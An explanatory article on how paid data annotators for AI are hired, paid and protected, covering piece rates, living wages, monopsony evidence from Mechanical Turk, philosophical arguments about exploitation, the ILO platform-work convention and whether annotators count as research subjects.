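# Fair treatment of paid data annotators: pay, consent, complaints and who sets the standards

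## Who annotates data for AI and how the work is arranged

AI developers and researchers pay data annotators, directly or through other companies, to produce or judge the data used to train and test AI systems. Models learn from patterns in examples, and people often have to make those examples first, by outlining pedestrians in photographs, marking angry reviews as angry, or writing the replies a good chatbot should give. After training, people check the model's output, and the cycle repeats when the model has to handle something new or its performance drifts. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), written by the Aapti Institute for the German development agency, uses the wider term "data work" to cover all of this as well as collecting raw data and moderating social media.

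### What annotators do

The oldest of these jobs is labelling, in which the annotator attaches a category, an outline or a transcript to a piece of data. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labelled images since 2018, described an especially grim example to the news agency AFP, whose report Dawn published as *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Annotators zoomed in on crime-scene photographs of dead people and outlined the wounds to prepare data for a system that would write autopsy reports.

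Chatbots brought a different task, judging answers. Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and the model gives two replies, one recommending cool water and the other butter. The annotator picks the first, and the developer uses many thousands of such choices to train the model towards the replies people prefer. Annotators also score single conversations against a list of criteria. On one project at Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data, they read chats in which users, many apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam, were practising their English, and scored how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. Josh Dzieza describes the project in *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine that 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

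The feature follows a former content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who had earlier worked on a more demanding Mercor project. She and several hundred others spent hours on each task, inventing questions that a user might ask a chatbot, writing the ideal answer to each, and explaining in detail what made the answer ideal. A developer can use such a list of criteria, called a rubric, to grade the model's later output.

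Annotators also try to make models misbehave so that developers can find and fix the failures. The industry calls this red-teaming. People who sued Scale AI, a large American data company, described having to converse with a chatbot on topics like "How to poison a person?", according to an AFP report in Dawn. Scale declined to discuss the lawsuits but told AFP that it always warns workers about such topics in advance and that they can stop at any time.

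### Who hires whom

The simplest arrangement is a crowd platform, a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific where a client, called a "requester", posts tasks directly. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) recruited people on Prolific to mark what opinion a sentence expresses about each thing it mentions (good food, slow service). Participants filled in a short questionnaire, gave informed consent on an online form, and were paid £9 an hour, in line with Prolific's recommendation. Platforms usually treat annotators as self-employed, a classification that annotators have challenged in court.

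A vendor, by contrast, sells finished annotation and manages the workers itself, often in an office. Many vendors are part of the outsourcing industry, which also runs call centres. GIZ distinguishes these generalists from firms that do only AI data work, such as Sama in Kenya and Uganda and CloudFactory in Nepal. Vendors operate in rich countries too. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, cites Covalen, whose Dublin staff provide AI training and other services to Meta, and GlobalLogic, whose American workers improved Google's Gemini models. Office annotators have a supervisor, a schedule and colleagues in the same room, which makes it easier to share information and to organise. But their contracts are often short, in many cases less than six months.

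Marketplaces for paid experts include Mercor, Surge AI and Scale's subsidiary Outlier. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes them as labour middlemen that recruit coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists and place them on projects for AI developers. According to a Mercor recruiting email reprinted in Horgan's *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), annotators apply once, with a résumé and an assessment, and join a pool as independent contractors. The email states that most contracts in the field have paid $40 to $70 an hour, but that joining the pool does not guarantee immediate work.

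Real companies do not fit neatly into these categories. Scale AI owns both Outlier and Remotasks, a platform for cheap piecework. Microsoft runs an internal platform where its staff post small tasks for outside workers recruited by vendors. Uber has begun offering labelling jobs to its drivers in 12 Indian cities. A client can also hire annotators directly. *GENDIS* (2026) engaged nine annotators from India, Kenya and Nigeria this way, for 10 to 12 hours each, at its institution's rates for short-term consultants.

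The annotators in that last case knew who wanted the data, which is unusual. Katya never found out whose model she was training, because her managers spoke only of "the client".

### A task from start to finish

To start a sentiment-labelling job on a crowd platform, for example, a worker needs an account from the platform and sometimes has to take a qualification test on sample tasks, which the platform or the requester sets and marks. These tests can be unpaid. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford and Berlin research project that rates platforms on how they treat workers, credits the platform Appen with cutting back its unpaid assessments.

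Next the annotator chooses a task from those on offer. This is the one step that belongs to the annotator, and competition can make the choice rather thin. Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, describes a mother of two in Caracas who logs in to Remotasks at 4 a.m. and, if she is fifteen minutes late, may find every task gone. (Mushro works for Sapien AI, itself an annotation firm.)

The annotator then labels the sentences according to the requester's guidelines and submits them. The requester, or a reviewer acting for the requester, decides whether the labels are good enough. That judgement is important and often not clear-cut. In the sentiment study, two annotators misread the guidelines and attached a sentiment to every available category. The requester decides whether to attribute such a mistake to careless work or to a badly written guideline.

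If the requester approves the work, the platform transfers the payment and takes a fee from the requester, the annotator, or both. If the requester rejects it, the annotator often gets nothing. Seven of the 16 platforms that Fairwork rated use escrow, which requires the requester to deposit the payment before the job begins. This ensures that the money is available but does not by itself settle whether the work merits payment. Two of these platforms, Elharefa and Terawork, also give workers the right to redo a rejected job at least once.

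Finally, the platform can deactivate an annotator by suspending or closing their account, which cuts off their access to work. About half of the rated platforms had an appeals process that met Fairwork's standard.

The steps are similar in a vendor's office, but different people make the decisions. The vendor chooses whom to hire, a supervisor assigns the tasks, and quality auditors check them, often against an accuracy target of 98 or 99 per cent. According to GIZ, an annotator who misses the target may lose a bonus, work unpaid overtime or lose the job. On an expert marketplace, entry can begin with an interview by an AI system. Katya's went well, and Mercor offered her work on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced in the chat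 channel that it was cancelled. Her work had not failed any review. Annotators whose work is good can still lose income when someone further up the chain no longer wants the data.

### Piece rates, minimum wages and living wages

Most platform work pays a piece rate, a fixed sum for each completed task. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five platforms, told AFP that she earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. Hourly pay depends on the worker's speed and on factors the piece rate doesn't cover, such as time spent looking for tasks. At 10 cents a task, someone who finishes 30 tasks in an hour earns $3. If finding those tasks took another half hour, the effective rate is $2 an hour, and a few rejected tasks would lower it further.

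Two common standards for judging such a rate are the minimum wage and the living wage. A minimum wage is the lowest pay that local law allows for employees, so an annotator whom the platform treats as self-employed usually has no claim to it. A living wage is an estimate of the pay needed for a decent life. The World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?* adopts the Global Living Wage Coalition's definition, which is the pay for a standard working week that covers food, housing, health care, education and other essentials for a worker and dependants, with something left over for unexpected events. A living wage is usually higher than the minimum wage, and paying it is usually voluntary. Companies that advertise fair pay do not all use the same standard. According to the World Bank, Sama pays a living wage, while the smaller annotation company Humans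 in the Loop promises to pay above the local minimum.

The living wage also assumes a full week of work, which few people on these platforms have.

### How many annotators there are, and where

Nobody really knows how many people annotate data for AI. The most widely cited figure is the World Bank's estimate of 156.4 million "microworkers", people who do small online tasks that take seconds or minutes. The bank's researchers surveyed internet users in 17 countries in 2022, used web-traffic data to extrapolate to the rest of the world, and estimated that there were about 435 million online gig workers of every kind. The microworkers are the 35.9 per cent of these who did at least some microwork.

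The figure of 435 million gig workers was the upper bound. A second method, which counted registered workers from platform data and web traffic, produced a total of 154 million, though the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* says that count leaves out China. Applying the same 35.9 per cent to the lower total gives about 55 million microworkers, roughly a third of the usual number. The World Bank warns that no reliable data sources exist.

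Even an accurate count of microworkers would not show how many people annotate data for AI, because the category includes people who solve captchas, fill in surveys and like social-media posts for money, and leaves out the vendors' office employees. The category also dates from before the boom that followed ChatGPT. There seems to be no global estimate of AI annotators alone. They probably number in the millions, but any more exact figure is guesswork.

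Company figures are narrower but not much easier to use, because they seem to count different things. Mercor counts about 30,000 people working through it in a week, whereas Scale AI puts its own total at over 700,000 graduates, according to English extracts from Dzieza's feature in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. Scale AI's figure looks more like a count of everyone registered with the company than of people working in a given week.

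The evidence on where annotators live is stronger. Most live outside the rich countries where most clients are based. The World Bank found that 84 per cent of workers on one of the largest microwork platforms came from low- and middle-income countries by 2023, up from half in 2009. India, the Philippines, Kenya and Venezuela appear in nearly every account, and many annotators also live in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Vietnam, Nigeria and Colombia. Data from a single platform can still be misleading. Few workers on the platform the World Bank studied were from sub-Saharan Africa, although Nairobi is a major centre for vendors.

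Annotators are mostly young and better educated than the simpler tasks require. About two-thirds of the World Bank's respondents had at least a bachelor's degree. Other reported characteristics, such as gender, depend heavily on whom the researchers reached. Men made up 55 per cent of the World Bank's sample and 76 per cent of those in *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), but 69 per cent of Mushro's 30 Latin American respondents were women.

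How much people rely on the income also varies, and short hours are poor evidence that they can do without it. The World Bank's microworkers typically worked under ten hours a week and drew less than a quarter of their income from it. Scale AI, summarising a study of American annotators by the consultancy Oxford Economics, reports that 94 per cent also had other work, studies or caring duties, and concludes that annotation is supplemental income. Scale has an interest in that conclusion, however, and caring for a relative does not provide an income. In Egypt, people averaged 12.3 hours a week on platforms, yet three out of four depended on the work to cover their bills.

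### The move towards specialists

In 2025 and 2026, demand shifted towards annotators with professional knowledge. According to Dzieza, training on ordinary people's ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs and the model can learn by trial and error. No comparable check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what good work in their fields looks like.

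Business Insider reported that in the autumn of 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI cut more than 500 generalist data labellers to favour better-paid specialists, and that Scale AI cut a team of generalist contractors. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. About 91 per cent of it came from companies that build AI models, and roughly two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays these figures from a financial document that The Information obtained. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star, reports that by the summer Mercor was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day. Divided among 30,000 people, that is about $133 each a day.

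The highest pay rates are far above any on the crowd platforms. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in September 2025 that the company paid an average of $95 an hour, and Horgan mentions that a competitor, Handshake AI, offered a mathematician between $185 and $400.

Companies still recruit people for ordinary annotation. The recruitment email that Horgan received in November 2026 was for "generalists", with no particular credential required. Specialists' work may not be secure, either. In July 2026 Mercor announced it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that builds simulated software environments where a model can practise a task and learn from the result. Some researchers expect these environments to replace human feedback in certain settings.

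High pay did not give Katya much say, either. She had been saving for the first and last month's rent on an apartment when the project disappeared. A few days later, on a Sunday evening, Mercor offered her another project, with an induction call in 45 minutes. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. She had agreed to the terms, and she liked the work. Was she owed anything beyond her hourly rate, such as notice, the client's name or a reason? The same question applies to the annotator in Caracas whose morning's work a reviewer rejects. Does the authority to decide belong to the two parties to the contract, a research ethics board, the companies that buy the data, a legislature or court, or the annotators acting together?

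## The view that freely accepted terms are fair

Mercor offered Katya a contract and she signed it. On the simplest view of fair treatment, the company owed her only what the contract promised. Nobody forced her to take the job, she preferred it to her other options, and Mercor had no duty to offer it.

Two employers' organisations, the World Employment Confederation and the International Organisation of Employers, add in their joint report *Diverse forms of work in the platform economy* (2022) that platform work is a valuable source of income for people left out of traditional employment. Training slides from ITCILO, the training centre of the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), list flexibility and low barriers to entry as benefits, but also list some challenges to workers' rights. Both benefits plausibly apply to annotators, since a student or a parent at home can label images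 for an hour without an interview, a commute or a fixed shift.

It's less clear how much annotators would give up for that flexibility. Scale AI's figure that 94 per cent of American annotators have other work, studies or caring duties is consistent with a need for flexible hours, but it doesn't show how much they value them. The mother in Caracas who logs in at 4 a.m. is allowed to log in at noon instead, but she would find no work then, so she isn't really free to choose her hours.

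Flexibility is a poor argument against higher pay, because a requester can pay 20 cents a task instead of 10 without making the annotator's hours any less flexible. Anyone who defends low pay on the grounds of flexibility must also argue that clients will offer less work if it costs more. Much of the practical case for leaving the terms alone rests on that prediction.

### The argument from choice

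The most careful version of this view comes from a debate about factories. Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, argues that a worker's choice matters morally even when all the options are bad, for two reasons. Choosing how to support oneself or one's family is an exercise of autonomy, which others should respect even if they think the choice unwise. A choice is also evidence of what the person prefers. Zwolinski imagines a kidnapper who asks a captive which of two meals she wants and then serves her the other. The kidnapper wrongs her further by ignoring her choice, even though it was hardly free.

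Zwolinski argues that people who choose a job from a few poor options probably prefer it to the others. Taking the job away will probably harm them and overrides a decision that was theirs to make, so he concludes that doing so is wrong, other things being equal. A ban can take jobs away, but so can minimum wages, safety rules and industry-wide codes of conduct if they raise costs until the employer leaves.

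This conclusion is narrower than it may look. Zwolinski does not claim that the employer behaves well, or even permissibly, only that third parties need a good justification before they interfere. Defending the employer takes a stronger principle, the "non-worseness claim". The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer formulated it in his book *Exploitation* (1996) and, as Berkey notes in *The Value of Fairness and the Wrong of Wage Exploitation* (2020), rejected it. Using the conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), the argument for annotators goes like this:

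1. A client has no duty to offer annotation work to any particular person, and does nothing wrong by hiring nobody.
2. The annotator accepts the client's terms voluntarily.
3. The client and the annotator are both better off with the deal than without it.
4. The deal harms nobody else.
5. A deal that meets all these conditions cannot be morally worse than no deal (the non-worseness claim).
6. Therefore, a client who hires the annotator on these terms does nothing wrong.

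The argument is hard to dismiss. Suppose one laboratory pays annotators in Nairobi $2 an hour, and another replaces its annotators with an automated grader. Critics will attack the first laboratory, although the second pays people in Nairobi nothing. Zwolinski gives a real example. In 1996, workers at a Nike plant in Indonesia earned 5,200 rupiahs a day and a typical farm worker earned 2,000, yet hardly anyone blamed Nike for failing to help the farm workers.

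One could accept the comparison and conclude instead that the laboratory with the automated grader may be worse than we thought, because rich companies have some duty to help poor people whether they hire them or not. But few people who complain about annotators' pay want to defend a general duty to hire.

Some annotation work doesn't meet the conditions. Someone who labels sentences for two hours and then has all the work rejected is worse off than someone who never took the task. A defender could reply that the annotator accepted a gamble that was good on average, but this works only if the annotator had some idea of the odds. Zwolinski admits that workers may lack important information, but argues for informing them rather than removing the job. For annotators this would be a substantial reform, since it would seem to require requesters to disclose their rejection rates and what a task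 really pays per hour. The same lack of information is a problem wherever a company relies on consent, as Scale AI does when it defends monitoring its contributors by saying they agreed to it.

Zwolinski has a better answer to the objection that poverty makes the choice unfree. Poverty is bad because it leaves people with few options, and removing the best one does not help them. I think this argument is decisive against simply banning low-paid annotation, but much weaker against asking the client to pay more.

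### How a deal can help both sides and still be exploitative

Wertheimer's main example is a rescue at sea. A ship in distress asked a nearby tug for help, and the tugmaster offered a rope for £1,000. The ship's master agreed, but later sued and recovered £800 because the court found the bargain too unreasonable to stand. Both sides had consented to the bargain and both gained from it, since even at £1,000 the shipowner was far better off than without a rescue.

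Wertheimer concludes that a price should be judged by what it would have been in a competitive market, where both sides are well informed and neither is under special pressure, rather than by whether the deal is better than nothing. John Locke similarly held in 1661 that it is unjust to charge a captain in distress £5,000 for an anchor if anchors usually sell for £100.

Exploitation can't be identified just by asking who gains more from a deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone dying of thirst who buys a bottle of water for $1,000. If the buyer values survival at $1 million, about 99.9 per cent of the gain goes to the buyer, so by that measure the thirsty person is exploiting the seller. An annotator who badly needs $5 might count as exploiting a rich client in the same way.

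Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, gives another argument against the non-worseness claim. If I bake a cake alone and offer you a slice, you can't complain that the slice is small. But if I own the oven and the ingredients and need your skill to bake the cake, it belongs to both of us, and I may not decide your share alone. Kates argues that defenders of the claim treat wages as slices of the employer's cake, when employer and worker baked it together. On this view, a client's freedom to choose whom to hire doesn't include a right to decide alone how the proceeds are divided.

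This fits annotation rather well. The client improved its model partly by using rubrics that Katya and her colleagues wrote. But joint production does not determine how large each share should be, and a model also depends on engineers, computing power and thousands of other annotators. Kates gives a reason to reject "she accepted it" as a complete answer, but does not say what hourly rate would be fair.

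Wertheimer's test gives a price in principle, but that price may be very low. If millions of people can do a task and few clients want it done, the competitive rate could be pennies.

### What employers owe people who depend on them

In *Needs Exploitation*, Snyder (2008) worries that a wage can match the competitive market price and still leave a full-time worker without enough to live on. Snyder starts from a duty that many moral theories accept, to help other people meet their basic needs. Normally we can choose whom to help and when. But Snyder argues that once an employer profits from a particular person's work, the employer owes this duty to that worker, and must give up as much of the gain as is reasonably possible until the worker can meet basic needs.

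How much an employer can reasonably owe a worker depends on how far the worker relies on the job. Part-time work creates lighter duties than full-time work, and a one-off job lighter ones still. Hiring a neighbour's child to wash a car, for example, does not create a duty to provide health insurance. Employers may also keep enough to live well, though not in luxury while their workers lack necessities.

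Snyder also makes an allowance for competition. He imagines Debbie, a manufacturer with thin margins who would go out of business if she raised wages. He thinks she does no wrong by paying less than a living wage, but should look for cheaper ways to help her workers, such as subsidised food or better safety.

Applied to annotation, this means a vendor with full-time office staff has much heavier duties than a researcher who buys ten minutes of someone's time. It is harder to apply to someone who lives on hundreds of ten-minute jobs. Three out of four platform workers in the Egyptian survey depended on the work to cover their bills, but they may not have depended much on any one requester. If each requester owes them very little, meeting all of those duties may still not give them a living. It makes more sense to assign the duty to the platform, since losing an account can end all of that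 income at once.

Hidalgo (2013), in *Do Employers Have Obligations to Pay Their Workers a Living Wage?*, rejects Snyder's appeal to dependence. If "dependent" means only that the worker relies on this income, Hidalgo denies that such reliance creates a duty to pay a living wage. A café may rely on one regular customer without that customer owing it a living. If "dependent" instead means that the worker has a moral claim on the employer's support, Snyder has assumed what he set out to prove. Snyder can reply that the employer, unlike the café's customer, has power over the worker and profits from the relationship, but then the duty rests partly on power and profit, not on dependence alone.

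### How much power requesters have over pay

Whether annotators' pay meets even Wertheimer's undemanding standard depends on how competitive the market is. Amazon Mechanical Turk looks competitive, with many requesters, many workers and tasks posted in one place. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) tested whether requesters there have monopsony power, which is the power to set a wage instead of having to match the going rate.

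They measured this power by the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage change in the number of people willing to do a requester's task when pay changes by 1 per cent. In a highly competitive market the elasticity is very large, because a requester who cuts pay slightly loses almost everyone to other requesters. At an elasticity of 0.1, a requester who cuts pay by 10 per cent loses only about 1 per cent of the workers.

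One method used records of about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017. If pay attracts workers strongly, well-paid batches should fill much faster. But well-paid tasks also tend to differ in other ways, such as being longer or harder. The researchers therefore trained one model to predict each batch's pay from its title, description, size and other features, and another to predict how long it would stay up. Batches that paid more than predicted filled only slightly faster than predicted, which gave an elasticity of about 0.08.

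The other method reanalysed five experiments that had randomised pay. In one, researchers recruited 1,800 workers who wanted to hear about future tasks, then offered them the same job, sorting product reviews into positive and negative, in three groups of 600. Each group saw only its own rate. At 3 cents 357 people accepted, at 4 cents 351, and at 5 cents 371, so raising pay by two-thirds hardly changed how many accepted. Another experiment tested a larger difference, 50 cents against $1.50, and found a similarly small response. The three recruitment experiments together gave an elasticity of 0.06. The other two, which offered people already doing a task more of the same work for a randomised bonus, gave somewhat higher figures, and the weighted average of all five was 0.14.

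Elasticities this low imply very low pay relative to the value of the work. Suppose 100 people will do a task for 10 cents each, or $10 in total. With an elasticity of 0.1, the requester must raise the rate by 10 per cent, to 11 cents, for everybody to attract one more person. The total rises to $11.11, so the extra worker costs the requester $1.11. A requester who stops at 100 people and 10 cents is behaving as if each person's work were worth about $1.10, eleven times the pay. In general, with elasticity *e*, a profit-maximising requester pays a fraction *e*/(1 + *e*) of what the work is worth. Dube and colleagues use a fuller model, which treats attracting workers separately from keeping them, and estimate that workers receive less than 20 per cent of their productivity.

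That last figure is an inference based on the assumption that requesters use all the power they have. Some surely don't, since a researcher may pay more out of conscience or copy what colleagues pay. The evidence for the elasticities is stronger, because very different methods gave similar results. But they come from one platform nearly a decade ago, so they are weak evidence about a mathematician choosing between Mercor and Handshake.

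Dube and colleagues suspect that requesters have so much power on an open website because workers differ in which tasks they like and because comparing tasks is difficult. Workers could not sort tasks by real hourly pay, and did not know which requesters would approve their work. Workers gained from the deal but probably got less than a competitive price, so the market seems to fall short of Wertheimer's standard in much the same way as the sea rescue did.

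### Whether higher pay would mean less work

Employer power also changes the argument about job loss. In a competitive market, clients already pay about what the work is worth to them, so a minimum rate makes some tasks unprofitable and clients withdraw them. But a client with the power to pay 10 cents for work worth $1.10 would still gain 90 cents if the minimum were 20 cents. The client may even want more workers than before, because hiring one more now costs 20 cents instead of $1.11. Wertheimer similarly argues that a price cap can help someone who faces a single rescuer, because the rescuer would still rather sell at the lower price than not sell, but can't help someone in a market where the price is already as low as it can go.

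Dube and colleagues therefore write that minimum pay for crowd work "may have an economic justification", but they did not test a pay floor. They estimated how strongly workers respond to pay, whereas job loss under a floor would depend on how clients respond. A researcher with a fixed grant of $1,000 can buy 10,000 labels at 10 cents but only 5,000 at 20 cents, however valuable the labels are. A company might move the work to another platform or country, or automate it.

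Zwolinski does not measure the effect either. He considers it plausible that companies will leave if they have to pay much more, but says that whether they would is an empirical question beyond his paper. He cites evidence that sweatshops usually pay more than other local jobs, which supports his claim that workers benefit from the work but doesn't show how many jobs would disappear at a higher wage.

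The risk from a pay floor probably varies a lot across the industry. It seems lowest where a requester pays far less than the labels are worth, and highest for a vendor in Debbie's position, with thin margins and a client who can easily go elsewhere. A direct test would compare the number of tasks and paid hours before and after a platform raised its minimum rate, ideally against a similar platform that didn't. It would also need to track who got the work, since clients who have to pay more may pass over beginners.

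### What employers argued in the 2025–2026 negotiations

Employers' representatives took a more moderate line when governments, employers and unions negotiated an international convention on platform work at the ILO. After the 2025 round, Ewa Staworzynska, whom The Jakarta Post (2025) identifies as spokesperson of the US employers' group, said the rules should recognise different kinds of employment status and not give employees and the self-employed the same rights and duties. The article, which looks like sponsored content from the Indonesian employers' association, also says the convention must respect each country's labour and business laws.

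According to Human Rights Watch (2026), employers' representatives and a few governments argued for "more flexible and less prescriptive rules" in the final negotiations. The organization, which had campaigned for stronger protections, describes this as an attempt to limit workers' rights.

None of this requires the non-worseness claim. Someone can think that many annotators are treated unfairly and still doubt that one set of rules suits both a full-time moderator in an office and a student who labels photographs on Sundays. Snyder would partly agree, because he thinks an employer's duties grow with the worker's dependence. But he would object to dividing workers by legal status. A self-employed annotator who works on one platform all week may depend on it more than a part-time employee depends on an employer.

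According to Human Rights Watch, Convention No. 193, which the ILO adopted in June 2026, guarantees a minimum wage only to employees and leaves governments to consider whether to extend it to self-employed workers. Platforms usually classify their annotators as self-employed.

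## The view that annotators should be protected as research participants

Some researchers think that people who annotate data for research should have the same protections as research participants. Unlike the minimum wage, these protections don't depend on employment status. For example, a psychologist who wants to test volunteers' memory needs their signed consent, and an independent board first has to agree that the risks are acceptable.

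### Where the rules come from and what an ethics board does

Modern research ethics grew out of medical scandals, which *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) recounts. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the discovery of Nazi experiments in concentration camps. In the United States, researchers in the Tuskegee study watched syphilis progress in 399 poor Black men from 1932 to 1972. They recruited the men by falsely promising free healthcare and left them untreated even after an effective treatment became available.

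In 1978 a national commission set out three principles in the Belmont Report. Respect for persons requires researchers to let people decide for themselves, and to protect those who are less able to. Beneficence requires them to weigh a study's benefits against its risks. Justice requires them to distribute burdens and benefits fairly, so that poor people, for example, don't bear the risks of research that mostly helps others. These principles became the basis of the Common Rule, federal regulations issued in 1991 and revised in 2018.

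The rule binds institutions that accept federal money or agree to follow it. Nearly all American universities apply it to all their research on people, and many countries have modelled their own rules on it. In Singapore, Nanyang Technological University's *What Is a Human Subject* gives almost the same definition of who is protected.

A university's ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews the plan for a study before the study starts. It checks what participants will be told, what could go wrong for them and how the researchers will protect their data, and it can demand changes or refuse approval. A study with no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of everyday life or a routine test, can get a faster review, and some studies are exempt. Shmueli and colleagues expect most language-annotation tasks to be exempt, but researchers can't grant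 themselves the exemption, so running even a harmless study on human subjects without asking the board breaks the rule, whether or not the board would have let it go ahead.

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, offers this kind of protection to its own reviewers. Its plan for an experiment on how they use a language model includes only reviewers who consent, replaces everyone's identity with a random string, and lists an ethics board at the University of Texas at Austin as a contact. Whether researchers owe the same protection to the annotators behind the conference's papers depends largely on whether the research counts as being about those annotators.

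### When an annotator counts as a human subject

The Common Rule, as quoted in Stanford's *Human Subject*, protects "a living individual" when a professional or student investigator conducting research obtains information by interacting with that person and then uses, studies or analyses it. It also protects living people when the investigator handles private information that identifies them.

Suppose an annotator outlines the pedestrians in a street photo, and a researcher uses the outlines to train a model. The researcher has interacted with the annotator and used the result, but the information is about the photo, so on a strict reading the annotator is not a human subject.

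A researcher might ask annotators to mark the more offensive of two jokes, and record their age, religion and country of birth to see how ratings differ between groups. Such a study is about the annotators, so they are human subjects.

Many tasks fall between these two. If the researcher drops the questions about background, the joke ratings still reveal something about the annotator's values. Shmueli and colleagues quote University of Washington guidance that asking what people think about something usually counts as asking about them. Even the street photo task may fall under the definition. Amazon Mechanical Turk gives the researcher each worker's ID, which Amazon links to a name, an email address and a bank account. Shmueli and colleagues argue that a researcher who obtains the ID therefore has identifying information, which brings the annotator under the second part of the definition.

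Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, defend the narrower reading with an argument from symmetry. Researchers often label small datasets themselves. Nobody thinks a linguist who marks the nouns in 200 sentences is experimenting on herself, and the task doesn't change when she pays someone else to mark 20,000 more, so either both are human subjects or neither is. If both were, a laboratory assistant who passes measurements to a colleague would be a human subject too, because the colleague has obtained information by interacting with the assistant and used it in research. Kaushik and colleagues consider that absurd and conclude that annotators doing this kind of work are closer to members of the research team.

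On this account, annotators become research subjects when the researcher studies them. In one experiment, some workers earned 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, and others earned an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. The researchers compared how the two groups wrote, so the data were about the workers.

Ethics boards disagree about what counts as research on human subjects. Kaushik and colleagues found that Whittier College's guidance may exclude interviews about "things, products, or policies", while Loyola University's covers nearly any study that interacts with people and leads to publication. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's board exempted all crowdsourced construction of language datasets from its oversight, including experiments on how best to collect the data. Kaushik and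 colleagues give such experiments as their clearest example of research on human subjects.

The larger problem is that whether the information is about the annotator has little to do with how dangerous the work is. Ephantus Kanyugi's colleagues outlined wounds in photographs of dead people. On the narrow reading they would not be human subjects, because the information they produced was about the photographs, while someone who rates mild jokes might be. Kaushik and colleagues accept that annotators who aren't subjects can still face serious risks, but think that employment and workplace-safety rules should address those risks. That is sensible as long as the rules cover the annotator, but they often don't cover the self-employed.

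Most commercial annotation falls outside the Common Rule. A company that takes no federal money and hasn't agreed to follow the rule can run the joke study without seeking anyone's approval, so the rule would have been little use to Katya. Shmueli and colleagues also worry that classing every crowdworker as a human subject would slow down university researchers but not their competitors in industry.

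### How splitting a study can avoid review

The first part of the definition applies to an investigator who both obtains information about people and uses it. Kaushik and colleagues point out that two teams can divide these steps between them:

1. One team pays workers to write questions, trains a model on the questions, and releases the dataset with an anonymous code for each worker. It has studied the questions and not the workers, so it may not need a review.
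2. Another team downloads the dataset and studies the workers. It has never interacted with them and can't identify them, so it may not need a review either.

This has already happened, apparently without anyone trying to evade the rules. Several teams released question-answering and reasoning datasets with anonymous worker codes. Later researchers used those datasets to train models that predicted which worker had written a given text. If a single team had done both in one study, it would have had to submit the study to a review board.

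A single team can also exploit the gap by filing the collection and the analysis as separate projects. The workers do the same tasks either way. Anonymous codes partly protect them from later misuse of the data, but not from bad treatment during the collection, such as not being warned about offensive material.

Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the rule. A team would then need approval before collecting data if it planned to publish a dataset that others could use to study the workers. Stanford's published wording does not include the word. The change wouldn't cover a team that keeps its data private between two projects, so Kaushik and colleagues also want boards to review related studies together. That would be hard to do well, because machine-learning researchers often think of a question only after they have the data.

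### What can go wrong for annotators

Language researchers have often assumed that hiring annotators is ethical as long as the pay is fair. A course at Carnegie Mellon taught students that "paid labeling does not require IRB approval". Shmueli and colleagues argue that paid annotators can still be research participants, and list five risks that remain even when the pay is good. They recommend that researchers weigh these risks whether or not an institutional review board (IRB) has to.

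One risk is psychological harm from disturbing material. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, had to arrange stress-relieving activities for people who annotated broadcast news, after reports of intense irritation and nightmares about the task. People who categorise hateful posts all day may well fare worse. Shmueli and colleagues note, however, that there is little research on crowdworkers, and they rely partly on studies of content moderators.

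Annotators can also reveal sensitive information about themselves. Shmueli and colleagues rate this risk as low for factual labels, medium for opinions and ratings, and high for text that annotators write themselves. Someone who makes up a story about a set of pictures may reveal a good deal about their life. The time a person spends on each item, which Mechanical Turk records automatically, can also be revealing.

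Annotators are also less anonymous than researchers think. Mechanical Turk used the same ID for a worker's other activity on Amazon, so searching the web for that ID could reveal the worker's product reviews and perhaps their identity. One research team printed workers' IDs in a figure.

Researchers may recruit vulnerable people without realising it. The Common Rule requires extra safeguards for groups including children, prisoners and economically disadvantaged people, but a requester on a crowd platform can't easily check who is doing the task. Taken literally, "economically disadvantaged" would cover a large share of the world's annotators, which suggests boards should apply these safeguards to crowdwork by default.

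The fifth risk, addiction to tasks that resemble games, is more speculative. Shmueli and colleagues cite an argument about rewards and dopamine, and point to a Mechanical Turk dashboard where workers set themselves daily targets, but they give no cases of annotators who became addicted.

### Whether pay can be too high

Ethics boards have traditionally worried about paying participants too much. The University of Virginia, which Shmueli and colleagues quote, accepts payment for time and inconvenience but warns against "undue inducement to participate". Boards fear that a large sum will lead people to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse, or to hide a reason why they shouldn't take part. For example, if a study paid $60 an hour to label videos of beheadings, someone who needed money for rent might hide a history of panic attacks.

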